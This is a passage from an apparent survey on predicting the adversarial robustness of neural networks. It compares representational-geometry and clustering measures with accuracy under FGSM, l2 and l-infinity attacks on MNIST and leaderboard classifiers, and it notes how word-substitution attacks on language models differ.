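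*RDI* (2025) instead scores a trained network by how tightly its internal features cluster within each class compared with the distance between classes. It reports that this score correlates more strongly with attack success than earlier measures based on the decision boundary, and that computing it takes a thirtieth as long as a PGD test. The score could be useful for screening if the correlation also holds among networks trained with the same method.

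### Representational geometry

Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, examine how far an attack moves a network's internal representation of an image, whether or not the network's answer changes. They trained 48 small fully connected networks on 1,000 MNIST images. They trained three on clean images only, and each of the others against one of three single-step attacks at one of five strengths.

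Their main measure, normalised displacement, is the average distance between the representations of a clean picture and its attacked version, divided by the typical distance between those of two clean pictures. If an attack moves representations by 2 units on average and those of clean pictures are typically 20 apart, the displacement is 0.1. They calculate it after compressing the last hidden layer to three dimensions. They also record how often the clean version is among the attacked picture's ten nearest neighbours.

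They report that the defences rank in opposite orders by accuracy and by geometry. Networks trained on what they call the ℓ∞ attack lost the least accuracy when tested on that attack, but their representations moved the most on average across all three attacks. However, the attacks differ in strength. FGSM changes every pixel by the full limit, while their ℓ∞ attack changes only the pixel with the largest gradient by that much and the others by less. At a limit of 16/255, the average ℓ2 length of their ℓ∞ perturbations is about a quarter of FGSM's.

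The disagreement largely disappears when every network is tested with the same attack. The table gives percentage accuracy at that limit, with an ℓ2 limit of 1 for the ℓ2 attack.

| Training images | FGSM test | ℓ2 test | ℓ∞ test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 29.6 | 43.0 | 76.6 |
| FGSM | 72.1 | 66.8 | 86.6 |
| ℓ2 | 68.4 | 69.6 | 86.5 |
| ℓ∞ | 53.1 | 58.9 | 82.1 |

In every column, the networks trained on the ℓ∞ attack are the least robust of the three defended groups, and they also rank last by geometry. Under FGSM, accuracy and geometry rank all three groups in the same order. Ismalej and colleagues recognise that the conflict arises because the tests differ in difficulty, and they recommend reporting both kinds of result. Here, though, accuracy under a common attack would have been enough to rank the defences.

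Geometry does add some detail. At twice this limit, training on the ℓ∞ attack improved accuracy under FGSM only about a quarter as much as training on FGSM itself, but it reduced displacement more than half as much. The representations became steadier without the answers becoming much more reliable. Measuring displacement also requires an attack, and computing the embeddings took longer than training the networks (35 minutes against 26 in total). Ismalej and colleagues did not test whether geometry predicts the robustness of new networks or improves on the input-gradient norm.

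### Transformers and language models

Kim and colleagues' main collection contains only ResNets. They checked their findings on more than 100 CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet networks from the public leaderboard, including some transformers. The input-gradient norm and several margin measures still had correlations of at least 0.25 in absolute value with the robust generalisation gap on all three datasets. But these figures combine transformers with convolutional networks, so they don't show how well a measure ranks transformers against one another. Kim and colleagues reported separate results by architecture for only two norm measures, and those correlations varied widely on CIFAR-10.

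All the comparisons in this section use image classifiers. The language-model experiments described earlier tested narrower questions, such as whether SAM makes word-substitution attacks less successful or how sharpness changes during an attack. They did not rank separately trained language models.

The image results would need to be tested separately on text, because an attacker who replaces words cannot make arbitrarily small changes. A bound on sensitivity per unit of input change must therefore apply over the full distance between the embeddings of the original word and its replacement. Robust accuracy also depends on which substitutions the test allows.
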